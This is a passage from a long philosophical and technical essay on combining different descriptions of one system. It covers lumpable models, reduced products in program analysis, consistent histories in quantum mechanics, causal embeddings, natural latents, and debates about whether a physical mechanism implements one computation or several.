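| High | 1 | 1 |

Each voltage has its own pair of labels, and the pair (1, 0) never occurs. If the inputs are High and Low, the AND labels are 1 and 0, which give 0, and the OR labels are also 1 and 0, which give 1. The output is therefore (0, 1), or Medium, which is correct. This works for all nine rows, so two engineers who each know only one of the logic gates could together predict every output voltage.

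It also helps the technician's colleague, who couldn't predict the OR output from an AND instruction. If the technician gives both labels of the input, the colleague can make a definite prediction.

But a channel's AND and OR labels cannot be set independently, because setting the AND label to 1 also sets the OR label to 1. A causal model that treated them as separate variables would have the same flaw as the model of Jørgensen and colleagues in which two binary digits stood for one four-valued variable. The joint model should instead have one three-valued variable for each channel. An agent whose choice depends on both readings at once has to take the dependence between the labels into account.

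The same problem arises whenever two descriptions depend on the same parts of a system. Suppose one pollster counts the votes in favour among voters 1 to 60, and another counts them among voters 40 to 99. A campaign that brings the first count to a particular number may also change the second, by an amount that depends on which voters it persuaded.

Two descriptions also have a *common coarsening*, which is the most detailed description that we can work out from either one alone. For the clock, this is whether the hour is odd or even, since we can tell that from either remainder. For the device, the common coarsening gives all three voltages the same label, because Low and Medium have the same AND label, and Medium and High have the same OR label. So there is no informative question about the voltage that both engineers can always answer. One engineer can still sometimes work out the other's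 label, because an AND label of 1 implies an OR label of 1.

If two descriptions each commute with the system's dynamics, their common coarsening does too. Two states have the same coarsened label if a chain of states connects them in which each neighbouring pair shares a label in at least one of the two descriptions. When the system takes a step, each neighbouring pair moves to states that share a label in the same description as before. The new states therefore still form a chain, and the states at its ends have the same coarsened label.

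### Two fair coins

The proof for refinements relies on each description giving a definite next label. Suppose instead that a system has three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The bit $c$ never changes, $a$ is set by a new fair coin toss at every step, and $b$ is $a$ XOR $c$, so $b$ equals $a$ if $c$ is 0 and differs from $a$ if $c$ is 1.

An observer who records only $a$ can model it exactly as a fair coin. So can an observer who records only $b$, since $b$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at each step, whatever $c$ is and whatever happened before. Both descriptions are lumpable. Someone who has both models and treats $a$ and $b$ as independent gets ¼ for both being 0 and ¼ for both being 1, so she expects them to match half the time. But they always match if $c$ is 0 and never match if $c$ is 1. Checking each model against records of its own variable would not reveal her error, however long the records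 were.

The two models give the chances for $a$ and the chances for $b$, but many joint distributions agree with both. The chance that both coins show 1 could be anything from 0 to ½. If a bet pays 1 when the coins match and costs 1 when they differ, its expected value could therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

In this example the common refinement is still a valid description, because $a$ and $b$ together determine $c$ and hence the whole state, but we can't calculate its probabilities from the two separate models. The refinement itself becomes invalid if $c$ repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 instead of staying constant. Both $a$ and $b$ are still exact fair coins, and together they still determine the present value of $c$. But they don't determine whether $c$ has just changed to this value or is about to change from it. The chance of a match at the next step depends on which is true, so the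 pair isn't lumpable even though each coin is.

If at least one of the two descriptions is deterministic, the two models do determine a valid joint model. When the next label in the first description is certain and the next label in the second has known probabilities, there is only one way to combine them. For example, an agent could safely combine the clock's remainders with an exact model of a coin.

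Common coarsenings remain valid even when both descriptions involve chance. Each group in the coarsening is a union of groups from the first description and also a union of groups from the second. If two states share a label in either description, lumpability gives them the same chance of moving into any of that description's groups, and therefore into any group of the coarsening. As before, a chain of such pairs links any two states with the same coarsened label, so those states also have the same chance of moving into each group of the coarsening. Two observers can therefore always reason safely with the information their descriptions share, although in the two-coin example they share none.

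### Combining analyses that only rule things out

Program analysers often combine abstractions that are sound but imprecise. Suppose one analysis finds that an integer $x$ is between 3 and 5, and another finds that it is even. Neither analysis identifies $x$, but together they show that it is 4.

The Cousots called a combination that exchanges information in this way a *reduced product*. If $a$ is a value from one analysis and $b$ a value from the other, the pair stands for the states that both allow:

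$$\gamma(a, b) = \gamma_1(a) \cap \gamma_2(b).$$

The analyser then replaces $a$ and $b$ with the most precise values that still cover these states. In the example, it narrows the range from "3 to 5" to "4 to 4".

The exchange can matter later in the program. Suppose the next line sets $y$ to half of $x$, rounded down, and the line after that divides by $y - 1$. From "3 to 5", the range analysis gets 1 or 2 for $y$, so $y - 1$ might be 0. The analysis of odd and even numbers can't exclude 0 either, because half of an even number may be odd, which makes $y - 1$ even. Without the exchange, both analyses would warn of a possible division by zero. If they exchange their results for $x$ first, $x$ must be 4, so $y$ is 2, $y - 1$ is 1, and the division is safe.

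This method needs no assumption about how the two analyses are related, because if the true state is in both sets, it is in their intersection. For the two coins, one analysis would give "0 or 1" for $a$ and the other "0 or 1" for $b$, so the combination would allow all four pairs. This is correct, unlike the prediction that the coins match half the time, but it is imprecise, since only two of the pairs can occur for a given $c$.

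Combining two abstractions can also reveal mistakes. If one analysis gives "exactly 5" and the other gives "even", no value satisfies both, so either the program never reaches that line or at least one analysis is unsound. This partly answers Demski and Garrabrant's question of how to tell a harmless approximation from an error when two levels disagree. If both levels are sound, they can't contradict each other about a state that actually occurs, though this isn't guaranteed for models that are only approximate.

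### A rule against combining descriptions

In all these examples, both descriptions are true of the same detailed underlying state. We may not know enough to combine them, but a correct joint description exists. Consistent histories, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that Robert Griffiths introduced in 1984, drops this assumption for some systems. Griffiths sets out its rules in *The Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014).

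In quantum mechanics, the states of a system are vectors, and a physical property corresponds to a set of vectors called a subspace. A *framework* is a list of mutually exclusive properties that together cover every possibility. For an electron's spin, "up or down" is one framework and "left or right" is another. Each is acceptable by itself, but no subspace corresponds to "up and left", so the two frameworks have no common refinement. Griffiths regards the phrase "up and left" as meaningless rather than false.

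A framework can also describe a sequence of properties at different times, which Griffiths calls a history. Quantum theory can assign probabilities to a family of histories only if the family meets certain *consistency conditions*. Roughly, the alternative histories must not interfere with one another, so that their probabilities add up correctly.

The three-box paradox of Yakir Aharonov and Lev Vaidman shows how two families can each meet these conditions when their common refinement does not. A particle can be in box A, B or C. *Consistent Histories and Quantum Reasoning* gives its initial state $\Phi$ and the state $\Psi$ in which a later measurement finds it as

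$$|\Phi\rangle = \frac{|A\rangle + |B\rangle + |C\rangle}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad |\Psi\rangle = \frac{|A\rangle + |B\rangle - |C\rangle}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Nothing acts on the particle between $\Phi$ and $\Psi$. The amplitude for getting from $\Phi$ to $\Psi$ through a particular box is the product of that box's coefficients in the two states, which is ⅓ for A, ⅓ for B and −⅓ for C. If a framework doesn't distinguish between two boxes, we add their amplitudes and square the sum to get a probability.

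Suppose our framework distinguishes only "in A" from "not in A" at the intermediate time. The probability of going through A is (⅓)² = 1/9, and the probability of going through the other two boxes is (⅓ − ⅓)² = 0. So if the particle started in $\Phi$ and ended in $\Psi$, it was certainly in A. But we could equally use a framework that distinguishes only "in B" from "not in B", and the same calculation shows that the particle was certainly in B.

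If we try to distinguish all three boxes, each has a probability of 1/9, for a total of ⅓. But the probability of getting from $\Phi$ to $\Psi$ is (⅓ + ⅓ − ⅓)² = 1/9. The total should equal this probability but doesn't, so the family with all three boxes violates the consistency conditions.

This differs from the case of spin, where the combined property doesn't exist at all. *Particle Path Through a Nested Mach-Zehnder Interferometer* (2016) discusses an interferometer version of the paradox and points out that the two families have a common refinement, but an inconsistent one. *Consistent Resolution of Some Relativistic Quantum Paradoxes* therefore counts two frameworks as compatible only if they have a consistent common refinement. This resembles the example in which $c$ repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 and each coin is lumpable but the pair is not. Unlike the two families, however, the coins have a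 more detailed state from which we can calculate everything about them.

Griffiths handles the paradox with the *single-framework rule*, which requires every step of an argument to use the same framework and forbids combining conclusions from incompatible ones. Physicists may still analyse a system in as many frameworks as they like. No framework is more fundamental than the others, and physicists choose one to suit their question. *A Consistent Quantum Ontology* (2011) compares this choice to choosing how coarsely to describe a classical system, but notes that the comparison does not extend to combining descriptions.

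The rule can look ad hoc. In 1997, Adrian Kent showed that two consistent families, given the same data, can assign probability 1 to mutually exclusive events. The rule prevents anyone from deriving a contradiction from this, but *Conceptual analysis of quantum history theory* quotes the complaint that any formalism "can be made free from contradiction by such a restriction". *The Logic of Consistent Histories* (2011) replies that an argument within one framework has the same structure as an argument in ordinary logic and so can't lead to a contradiction. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why we should have to stay within one framework, which is what the complaint is about.

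A better defence is that the consistency conditions can be checked without first finding a contradiction. In the three-box case, anyone can calculate that the three probabilities sum to ⅓ when they should sum to 1/9, and reject the combined family for that reason. This makes the rule less arbitrary, but it still doesn't determine where the particle was. Griffiths accepts that there may be no single answer. He gives up *unicity*, the assumption that there is exactly one true state of the world at each moment, and suspects that many of his critics still rely on it. *The Consistent Histories Formalism and the Measurement Problem* (2015) denies that its objections depend on unicity.

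*Quantum influences and event relativity* (2024) argues that the paradox is worse for consistent histories than for the standard theory. In the standard theory, an observer who looks in box A interacts with the particle differently from one who looks in box B, which could explain why they get different results. Consistent histories can't use this explanation because, in both families, nothing acts on the particle between the initial and final states.

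We can still combine the AND and OR descriptions of Shagrir's device. Griffiths argues that the relevant properties of large objects are compatible for all practical purposes, so one framework is enough to describe those properties. An ordinary circuit with distinct voltage ranges counts as a large object.

### Joining models of different parts

Researchers often have detailed models of different parts of a system and want a single model of the whole. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends causal abstraction to this case. An ordinary causal abstraction relates a detailed model to the whole of a coarser one, while an *embedding* relates it to only a part. Several detailed models can therefore be embedded in the same coarse model.

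Their example is a forest. One team has modelled hunters, deer, squirrels and berries, and another has modelled wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. An ecologist wants a model with only hunters, predators, deer and squirrels, so she adds wolves and eagles together to get predators, adds the two species of deer together, and leaves out the berries.

An embedding has to preserve the pattern of causes. If two variables in the coarse model have counterparts in the detailed one, then a causal path between them that bypasses the other shared variables must exist in both models or in neither. The same applies to common causes. This requirement doesn't constrain the numerical values, so Schooltink and Zennaro also define an error, the largest difference between the results of the two routes round the square. An embedding is *consistent* for observations or for interventions if the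 corresponding error is zero.

Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if every embedding is consistent and covers all the variables of its detailed model, the coarse model correctly joins the parts at its own level of detail, though other models may do so too. In one of their examples, a model of $X$ and $Y$ and a model of $Y$ and $Z$ share the variable $Y$. The two models fix the joint distribution of each pair, but more than one distribution of $Z$ given both $X$ and $Y$ fits them. If $Y$ is irrelevant to the other two, the models don't determine how $X$ and $Z$ are related, as with the two coins. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the coarse model would be unique if at least one embedding constrained each causal or confounding link in the joint model.

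They also tested the method as a way to merge data. They simulated a forest, gave the two teams separate samples of 2,000 and 4,000 observations, and estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when the estimated distribution matches the true one. The error was about 0.34 with one team's data, 0.77 with the other's and 0.22 with the merged data. Both teams had observed deer and squirrels, so merging only added more observations of the same pair.

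Estimating the joint distribution of hunters and predators is riskier because neither team observed both. Schooltink and Zennaro estimate it by filling the gaps in each observation with values from similar ones. But how hunters and predators vary together in the filled-in data depends partly on the method used to fill the gaps, and the observations alone might fit several joint distributions.

The simulated forest also shows that a convenient total may not be a valid causal variable. In the equations that generate the data, as long as no population reaches zero, an extra wolf removes one red deer and one fallow deer, and an extra eagle removes two fallow deer. Adding one predator therefore has a definite effect on the total number of deer, which falls by two either way. Its effect on squirrels, as with total cholesterol, depends on which kind is added. An eagle removes five squirrels directly,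 and each fallow deer lost allows another half a squirrel, so an extra eagle means four fewer squirrels and an extra wolf means half a squirrel more. Merging the data gives a better estimate of how deer and squirrels vary together, but it does not make "add one predator" a well-defined intervention on squirrels.

### When two agents' variables translate

Schooltink and Zennaro assume that we already know how each model's variables correspond to those of the coarse model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a correspondence must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains these observations with a *latent*, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly. The two latents may be very different, but each must explain all the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$,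 much as the summaries of two distant stars do in Wentworth's earlier condition.

Wentworth and Lorell call this requirement *mediation*. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of any latent Bob might choose that satisfies mediation, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. They prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that one could work out its value from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

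If Alice's latent is redundant, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each contain all the information about it. Any information they share must pass through Bob's latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that latent. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$, and he could use $X_2$ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine her latent.

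In a gas at equilibrium, a careful measurement of either of two well-separated regions gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of the molecules in the two regions are approximately independent. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent, and an agent with a completely different theory of gases would still need one or more variables from which we could work it out. If those variables also form a natural latent, we could work them out from the temperature too.

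An exact natural latent of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is their common coarsening. The latent is redundant, meaning that it can be determined from either observation alone, so the common coarsening determines it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent in turn determines every other redundant variable, including the common coarsening. An exact natural latent exists only when the common coarsening explains all of the dependence between the two observations, so many pairs have none.

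The two-coin system has a natural latent if we compare different times. Let $X_1$ be the values of both $a$ and $b$ today and $X_2$ their values tomorrow, and suppose nobody knows the constant $c$ beforehand. Either day's values reveal $c$, because they show whether the coins match. Once we know $c$, the two days' values are independent. So $c$ is a natural latent, and any model that fully explains the relation between the days must contain enough information to determine $c$. An observer who records only one coin sees no relation between the days and has no reason to include $c$.

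Suppose two accurate meters both read the output of Shagrir's device as Low, Medium or High. Neither the AND label nor the OR label explains why the meters always agree. If the AND label is 0, for example, both meters might read Low or both might read Medium. The natural latent is the three-level voltage, which is the common refinement of the two labels. But if the meters could only distinguish High from the other two levels, the AND label would be the natural latent. So the description the theorem supports depends on the choice of observations, which Alice and Bob have to share.

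The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side comes up more often, then does the same again. The two batches usually give the same result, except when the coin is nearly fair. Someone who knows all the tosses in one batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. The guarantee weakens as the number of separate observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 observations.

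Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, Alice and Bob may not know how to find it. The guarantee also covers only prediction. Suppose two laboratories measure total cholesterol in the same blood sample, and neither measures LDL or HDL. The total is a natural latent between their results, so Alice and Bob can translate it perfectly, but they still can't use it to work out how a diet would affect heart disease.

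### Rules for joint use

An agent with two exact, deterministic descriptions can run them side by side and use both results. If the descriptions are only sound, it can reject every possibility that either one excludes. It should not multiply probabilities from separate models unless it has reason to think the quantities are independent, or has observed them together. Without such evidence, it can give the range of answers that both models allow, or restrict itself to questions that their common coarsening can answer.

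Before acting, the agent also has to check which details in the other description its instruction leaves unspecified. If those details could affect the outcome, the agent must specify the action in both descriptions, using only combinations that can occur. If no valid joint description exists, as with the three boxes, it has to answer each question within one description and keep the conclusions separate.

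The foreman with a street map and a schematic diagram of the water mains has no joint description of where the pipes lie. The two maps allow many possible layouts, all with the right connections, and some may put a pipe where he wants to dig. If he digs a few careful trial holes and marks the pipes he finds on the street map, he can rule out many of these layouts before he brings in the digger.

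## Why one mechanism can be said to run several computations

Combining the AND and OR descriptions of Shagrir's device recovers its three voltages, but doesn't determine whether the device is an AND gate or an OR gate. *Computational indeterminacy* is the claim that the physical facts do not determine which of several computations a mechanism runs. The claim has a strong and a modest version, which people often confuse. The strong version, from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, is that almost any object implements almost any computation. The modest version is that an ordinary computing device can implement a few different computations equally well. The best-known reply to Putnam defeats only the strong version.

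### Putnam's construction

In 1967 Putnam proposed functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He rejected it in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, meaning every machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. If that is true, a rock has the organisation of a mind, along with every other organisation.

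Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, illustrate the construction with a system that changes its physical state every minute from 12:00 to 12:07. It goes through eight states, S0 to S7, and never returns to an earlier one. Here are two ways to label them:

| Time | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 | 12:07 |
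|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 |
| 1 means "S0, S2, S4 or S6" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 means "S0, S1, S2 or S3" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recipe works for any automaton. One lists the states the automaton would go through in eight steps, then uses them in order as labels for the successive physical states. Because no physical state occurs twice, none needs two different labels. Several physical states may share a label, but this is also true of real computers, where slightly different charges in a memory cell all count as 1. Searle's version of the example is a wall that runs the word processor WordStar.

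Requiring an object to have the right inputs and outputs restricts how it behaves, but not what we can say happens inside it. Putnam considers an object that receives the string "111111" at 12:00 and prints "11" at 12:07. We can label its intermediate states to match those of any automaton that would print the same string after the same input. Putnam concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

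### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's labelling does not amount to implementation. An automaton's rule covers every state it could be in, including those it never enters on a particular run, whereas Putnam labels only the states the rock actually went through. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it would have entered a physical state with no label, and nothing guarantees that its later states would have followed the rule. The commuting condition described earlier has to hold for every detailed state, but Putnam checks it for only one history.

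But a slightly more complicated object can meet this demand. Suppose it contains a clock that never repeats a reading and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. Take an automaton that goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. We use the dial to stand for its starting state, and label each combination of dial and clock with the state the automaton would have reached by then:

| Dial position | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 |
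|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | A | B | C |

Whatever the dial's position, each label is followed by the correct next label, so the object now makes all the counterfactual transitions correctly, although it is still only a clock and a dial. Chalmers pointed this out and added a further requirement because of it.

The states of most computations have parts. A computer with 1,000 one-bit memory cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, each made up of the values of the individual cells, and each cell's next value depends on particular other cells. Chalmers calls a machine described in this way a *combinatorial-state automaton*. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each component of the state, and these parts must affect one another as the automaton's rule specifies. The dial fails this requirement because it has a position for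 each complete state but no part that stands for, say, the seventh bit. Constructive causal abstraction has a similar requirement that each abstract variable have its own cluster of detailed variables.

Shagrir's device passes both tests, since its channels are separate and both tables hold even for combinations of voltages that never occur in use. Chalmers's reply therefore explains why a rock's changes do not show that it runs WordStar, but it gives no reason to prefer AND to OR. He accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and does not find this alarming.

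Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to the first requirement. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program, meaning the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. If a conscious experience depends only on what happens in a brain, it seems odd for it to depend also on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. This is a serious worry for theories of consciousness, but it matters less for an agent that plans, because such an agent has to work out what would follow from actions it won't take, and a trace doesn't include that information.

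### The multiple-computations theorem

Hemmo and Shenker use the name "multiple-computations theorem" for the modest claim. They argue that it belongs to statistical mechanics, the part of physics that relates the exact states of systems to coarser quantities such as temperature. We can set out their argument in six premises:

1. At each moment a physical system is in one exact state, its *microstate*, and the laws of motion determine how this changes.
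2. Different microstates can be alike in some respect, such as the voltage at a terminal. Each such respect sorts the microstates into groups, called *macrostates*.
3. The possible microstates form a continuum, so there are infinitely many ways to sort them.
4. Two things fix a computation: the system's dynamics, and a *value assignment* that selects one way of sorting and calls some macrostates 1 and others 0.
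5. In some systems, the same course of microstates matches different computations under different value assignments.
6. All these ways of sorting describe aspects of the same microstate, and physics does not make any of them more real than the others.

A complete physical description of such a system therefore doesn't single out one computation as the one it runs. A labelling is a choice of macrostates, and physicists make the same kind of choice when they describe a gas by its pressure instead of some other summary of its molecules.

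Premise 4 is the simple mapping account of computation, which is lenient enough to count Putnam's rock as computing. The argument does not depend on this leniency, because premise 5 also holds on stricter accounts. Hemmo and Shenker take premise 5 from examples in the literature and treat it as uncontroversial. Premise 5 is already most of the conclusion, so "theorem" overstates what the argument establishes. Hemmo and Shenker do add an explanation of why such examples are possible and why looking more closely at the system's physics won't determine which computation it is running.

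Premise 6 is easier to dispute, because only some macrostates take part in simple laws. For example, an ideal gas obeys the ideal gas law when its energy is distributed among its particles in a particular way, and one could argue that this makes the corresponding macrostate more natural than an arbitrary collection of microstates. Hemmo and Shenker reply that we notice the regularities our senses and instruments respond to, and that other macrostates may have regularities we have never detected. In any case, both groupings in Shagrir's device obey a simple and exact law, so we couldn't use regularity to choose between them.

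They see three problems. First, if a mind is a computation and one brain runs several, the brain may have several whole minds. Second, we need to explain why we see a laptop as running one particular program. Third, unless we restrict what counts as implementing a computation, objects that nobody regards as thinking will run some of the computations that supposedly make up thought. Their solution is to identify mental states with particular physical states of the brain, which is one of several proposed criteria.

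### Grouping states and interpreting them

Two engineers can disagree about what a circuit computes because they sort its voltages into different groups, or because they agree on the groups but disagree about what each group stands for. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call the first *functional* indeterminacy and the second *interpretative* indeterminacy.

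Their example of functional indeterminacy is a three-level device like the second one in Shagrir's pair. It outputs High if exactly one input is High, Low if both inputs are Low, and Medium otherwise. It computes exclusive-or (XOR) if Medium counts as 0, and OR if Medium counts as 1. Swapping the symbols 0 and 1 can't turn one of these functions into the other. XOR outputs 1 in two of its four rows, and still does after the swap. OR outputs 1 in three rows, and the swap turns it into AND, which outputs 1 in only one. So the two interpretations differ in how they group the voltages, and not just in how they label the groups.

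For interpretative indeterminacy, take a machine that adds. If its inputs are 1 and 2, its output is 3. Now let each physical quantity that stood for $x$ stand for $2^x$ instead. The inputs become 2 and 4, and the output becomes 8. This works in general because

$$2^{x+y} = 2^x \times 2^y,$$

so the adder is also a multiplier. Slide rules use this relationship. The user places two lengths end to end, which adds them, but the scale is logarithmic, so the numbers printed on it multiply.

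One circuit can have both kinds of indeterminacy. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages. At a fine grain, it multiplies numbers, or adds them if we take each voltage to represent its own logarithm. If each input is always either high (0.8 to 0.9 volts) or low (below 0.5 volts), two high inputs give an output of at least 0.64 volts, and any other pair gives less than 0.45. At a coarser grain, then, the device is an AND gate if we count voltages above 0.5 as 1 and those below as 0, and an OR gate if we swap the labels.

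The AND/OR device also combines the two kinds of difference. Its columns put Medium in different groups, which is a functional difference, but swapping 0 and 1 in either column gives the other column's function. The XOR/OR device is a cleaner case because no renaming makes its two groupings agree.

Not every system is ambiguous both in how its physical states are grouped and in what each group means. A majority gate, which outputs whichever symbol most of its three inputs have, remains a majority gate when we swap 0 and 1. The physics of an ordinary electronic gate may favour one way of grouping its voltages while still leaving open which group means "true".

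Differences in interpretation are easier to reconcile than differences in how voltages are grouped. An engineer who thinks a machine adds can translate every prediction for a colleague who thinks it multiplies, because each $x$ corresponds to exactly one $2^x$. Engineers who group voltages differently can't always translate their predictions. If the XOR label of an output is 0, the voltage may be Low or Medium, so its OR label could be 0 or 1.

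Philosophers also disagree about whether a change of interpretation changes the computation. Some hold that the adder and the multiplier are one computing system with two uses. In *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, Williams (2024) similarly distinguishes structural from semiotic ambiguity. He describes a single change to a pattern of bits that we can read as any of four computations, one of which draws a line on a screen.

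Both kinds of indeterminacy become extreme without restrictions. Papayannopoulos and colleagues regard arguments like Putnam's as the limiting case of functional indeterminacy. The limiting case of interpretative indeterminacy is a *deviant encoding*, which assigns meanings to a simple machine's symbols so that the machine appears to solve a very hard problem, or even one that no computer can solve.

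### Computing relative to a decoding map

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, distinguish *constructed* computers from *non-constructed* ones. A constructed computer has a *decoding map* from its physical states to logical ones, which an engineer chose in advance and used to build it. In a manufactured computer, for example, the designer decides which voltages mean 1. Nobody chose such a map for a non-constructed computer, such as a brain or an ant colony, so scientists have to infer one or impose one.

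They then define what it is for a physical system to *emulate* a computation. Let $f(t, t', x)$ be the physical state at time $t'$ of a system that is in state $x$ at time $t$, and let $g(t, t', y)$ be the same for the states of the computation. The encoding $\varphi$ gives each computational state $y$ its own set of physical states, and these sets do not overlap. The physical system emulates the computation if, for all the times and all $y$,

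$$f(t, t', \varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t, t', y)).$$

We can predict the computation by choosing any physical state that stands for $y$, letting the system run from $t$ to $t'$, and decoding the result. This is the commuting square again, with the decoding map as the abstraction.

The definition excludes some systems that others have called computers. Mathematicians have constructed idealised fluid flows in which a particle's path enters a certain region exactly when a given Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, halts. Wolpert and Korbel don't count these flows as emulating the machine, because the construction provides no way to read the machine's intermediate steps from the fluid. By contrast, a frictionless billiard table can emulate a logic circuit in which a ball's presence or absence at a particular place stands for 1 or 0.

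The definition rarely picks out a single computation for a natural system. Wolpert and Korbel say that many computations, often infinitely many, fit such a system. They consider it ill-posed to ask which one is "the" computation, and instead ask for the set of all computations the system emulates. A report that a brain region computes some function is therefore incomplete without the map between the region's physical states and the states of the computation.

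They support the claim about infinity with a short argument. A universal Turing machine takes a program $p$ and some data $x$, and produces whatever $p$ would produce from $x$. If we fix $p$ and treat only $x$ as the input, the same machine is a special-purpose computer for that program, and we can do this for every program. Any natural system that behaves like a universal machine can therefore be seen as performing infinitely many computations. However, each program requires the system to start in different physical states. The argument therefore shows that one set of physical laws can support many computations, but not that a single run performs more than one of them, for which we still need examples like Shagrir's.

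Wolpert and Korbel also discuss how an encoding or decoding map can perform the computation that we credit to the machine. In the extreme case, the encoding puts the answer into the initial state, and the system only has to stay as it is. Putnam's rock is similar, because somebody must work out what the automaton would do before labelling the rock's states, and the rock supplies only a succession of different states. Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting how hard the maps may be to compute, for example by requiring *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a limit makes it harder to credit a simple object with a difficult computation. It rules out neither labelling of the AND/OR device, since each only requires comparing a voltage with a threshold.

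### Stoica's dilemma

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, tries to show that the strong kind of indeterminacy affects real computers, counterfactuals included. He considers programs that keep their input in memory and run alongside a clock that never repeats. Two runs with different inputs then never pass through the same state. We can therefore exchange the labels of the two runs at every moment, so that each state of one run gets the label of the corresponding state of the other. If $F$ is one step of the program and $R$ is the exchange,

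$$R(F(s)) = F(R(s)),$$

so the relabelled machine still follows the program's rule. It follows that we can read a run on any one input as a run of the same program on any other.

Stoica's example is a program that checks whether two friends have divided some coins fairly. There are three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, worth 60 cents in all. The program checks only the division that gives everything to one friend, and finds a difference of 60 cents. We can decode the result for any other division from this one. Suppose the other friend receives two 5-cent coins and both 10-cent coins, worth 30 cents. The decoder subtracts twice that amount and gets 60 − 60 = 0, so the division is fair.

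The obvious objection is that the decoder, rather than the machine, checked the division. Stoica grants that his decoding amounts to undoing the original calculation and doing the new one, but he maintains that the new one had already taken place in encrypted form. Wolpert and Korbel's limit would not exclude his decoder, because checking one division takes polynomial time. Excluding it would require a stricter rule, perhaps that the decoder must do less work than the machine.

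Chalmers's requirement of separate parts excludes it, because to decode the total we have to look at the record of who received which coins as well as at the memory cells that hold the total. Stoica rejects this requirement, arguing that if a computation had to run on hardware structured like its data, no universal computer could exist, because such a computer simulates machines with very different structures. He seems to be attacking a stricter rule than Chalmers needs. A laptop simulating a larger machine can use several of its own memory cells for each simulated cell, and the simulated cells still have separate physical parts.

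If we accept Stoica's liberal notion of implementation, then either any system that implements a mind implements many contradictory minds at once, or thinking is not computation. He argues for the second option with what an early version of the paper calls an indexical argument, one that depends on who and where the reasoner is. Each reader has to work through the argument themselves.

If your mind is a computation, then by Stoica's theorem your brain also implements minds with every other possible set of beliefs and memories. Very few of these sets are coherent, and the number of possible minds grows exponentially with the number of inconsistencies we allow. This remains true if we count only minds that remember reading his paper. If you are equally likely to be any of these minds, you should expect your beliefs to be wildly inconsistent. You find them reasonably consistent, so your mind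 is probably not a computation.

Stoica puts this in terms of Bayes' theorem. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the mind is a computation and $C$ the observation that your mind is consistent. Then

$$P(H \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(C \mid H)\,P(H) + P(C \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

He takes $P(C \mid H)$ to be almost zero and $P(C \mid \neg H)$ to be 1. If $P(C \mid H)$ were 10⁻²⁰, a reader who began with even odds would then assign $H$ a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The value of 1 is too high, since people have delusions whatever minds are made of, but lowering it to ½ would only double the resulting probability.

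The weakest premise is that you are equally likely to be any of the minds. Stoica argues that because relabelling turns each mind into any other without changing the dynamics, the probabilities should not favour any of them. But a symmetry in the dynamics does not determine the chance of being one mind rather than another. With a suitable key, we can decrypt a page of English into any text of the same length, and almost all of these texts are gibberish, but we don't conclude that someone who opens a book should expect gibberish. A defender of computation could say that minds which need enormous, specially made decoding keys count for much less, or are not minds at all. Stoica would have to refute this to get his tiny value for $P(C \mid H)$.

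He also admits that a computer simulating a consistent person could follow the same reasoning and wrongly conclude that it was not a computation. He considers such a simulation a "computational zombie", with no real mind to be wrong about. But this reply assumes the argument's conclusion, so it can't reassure a reader who is still deciding whether to accept it.

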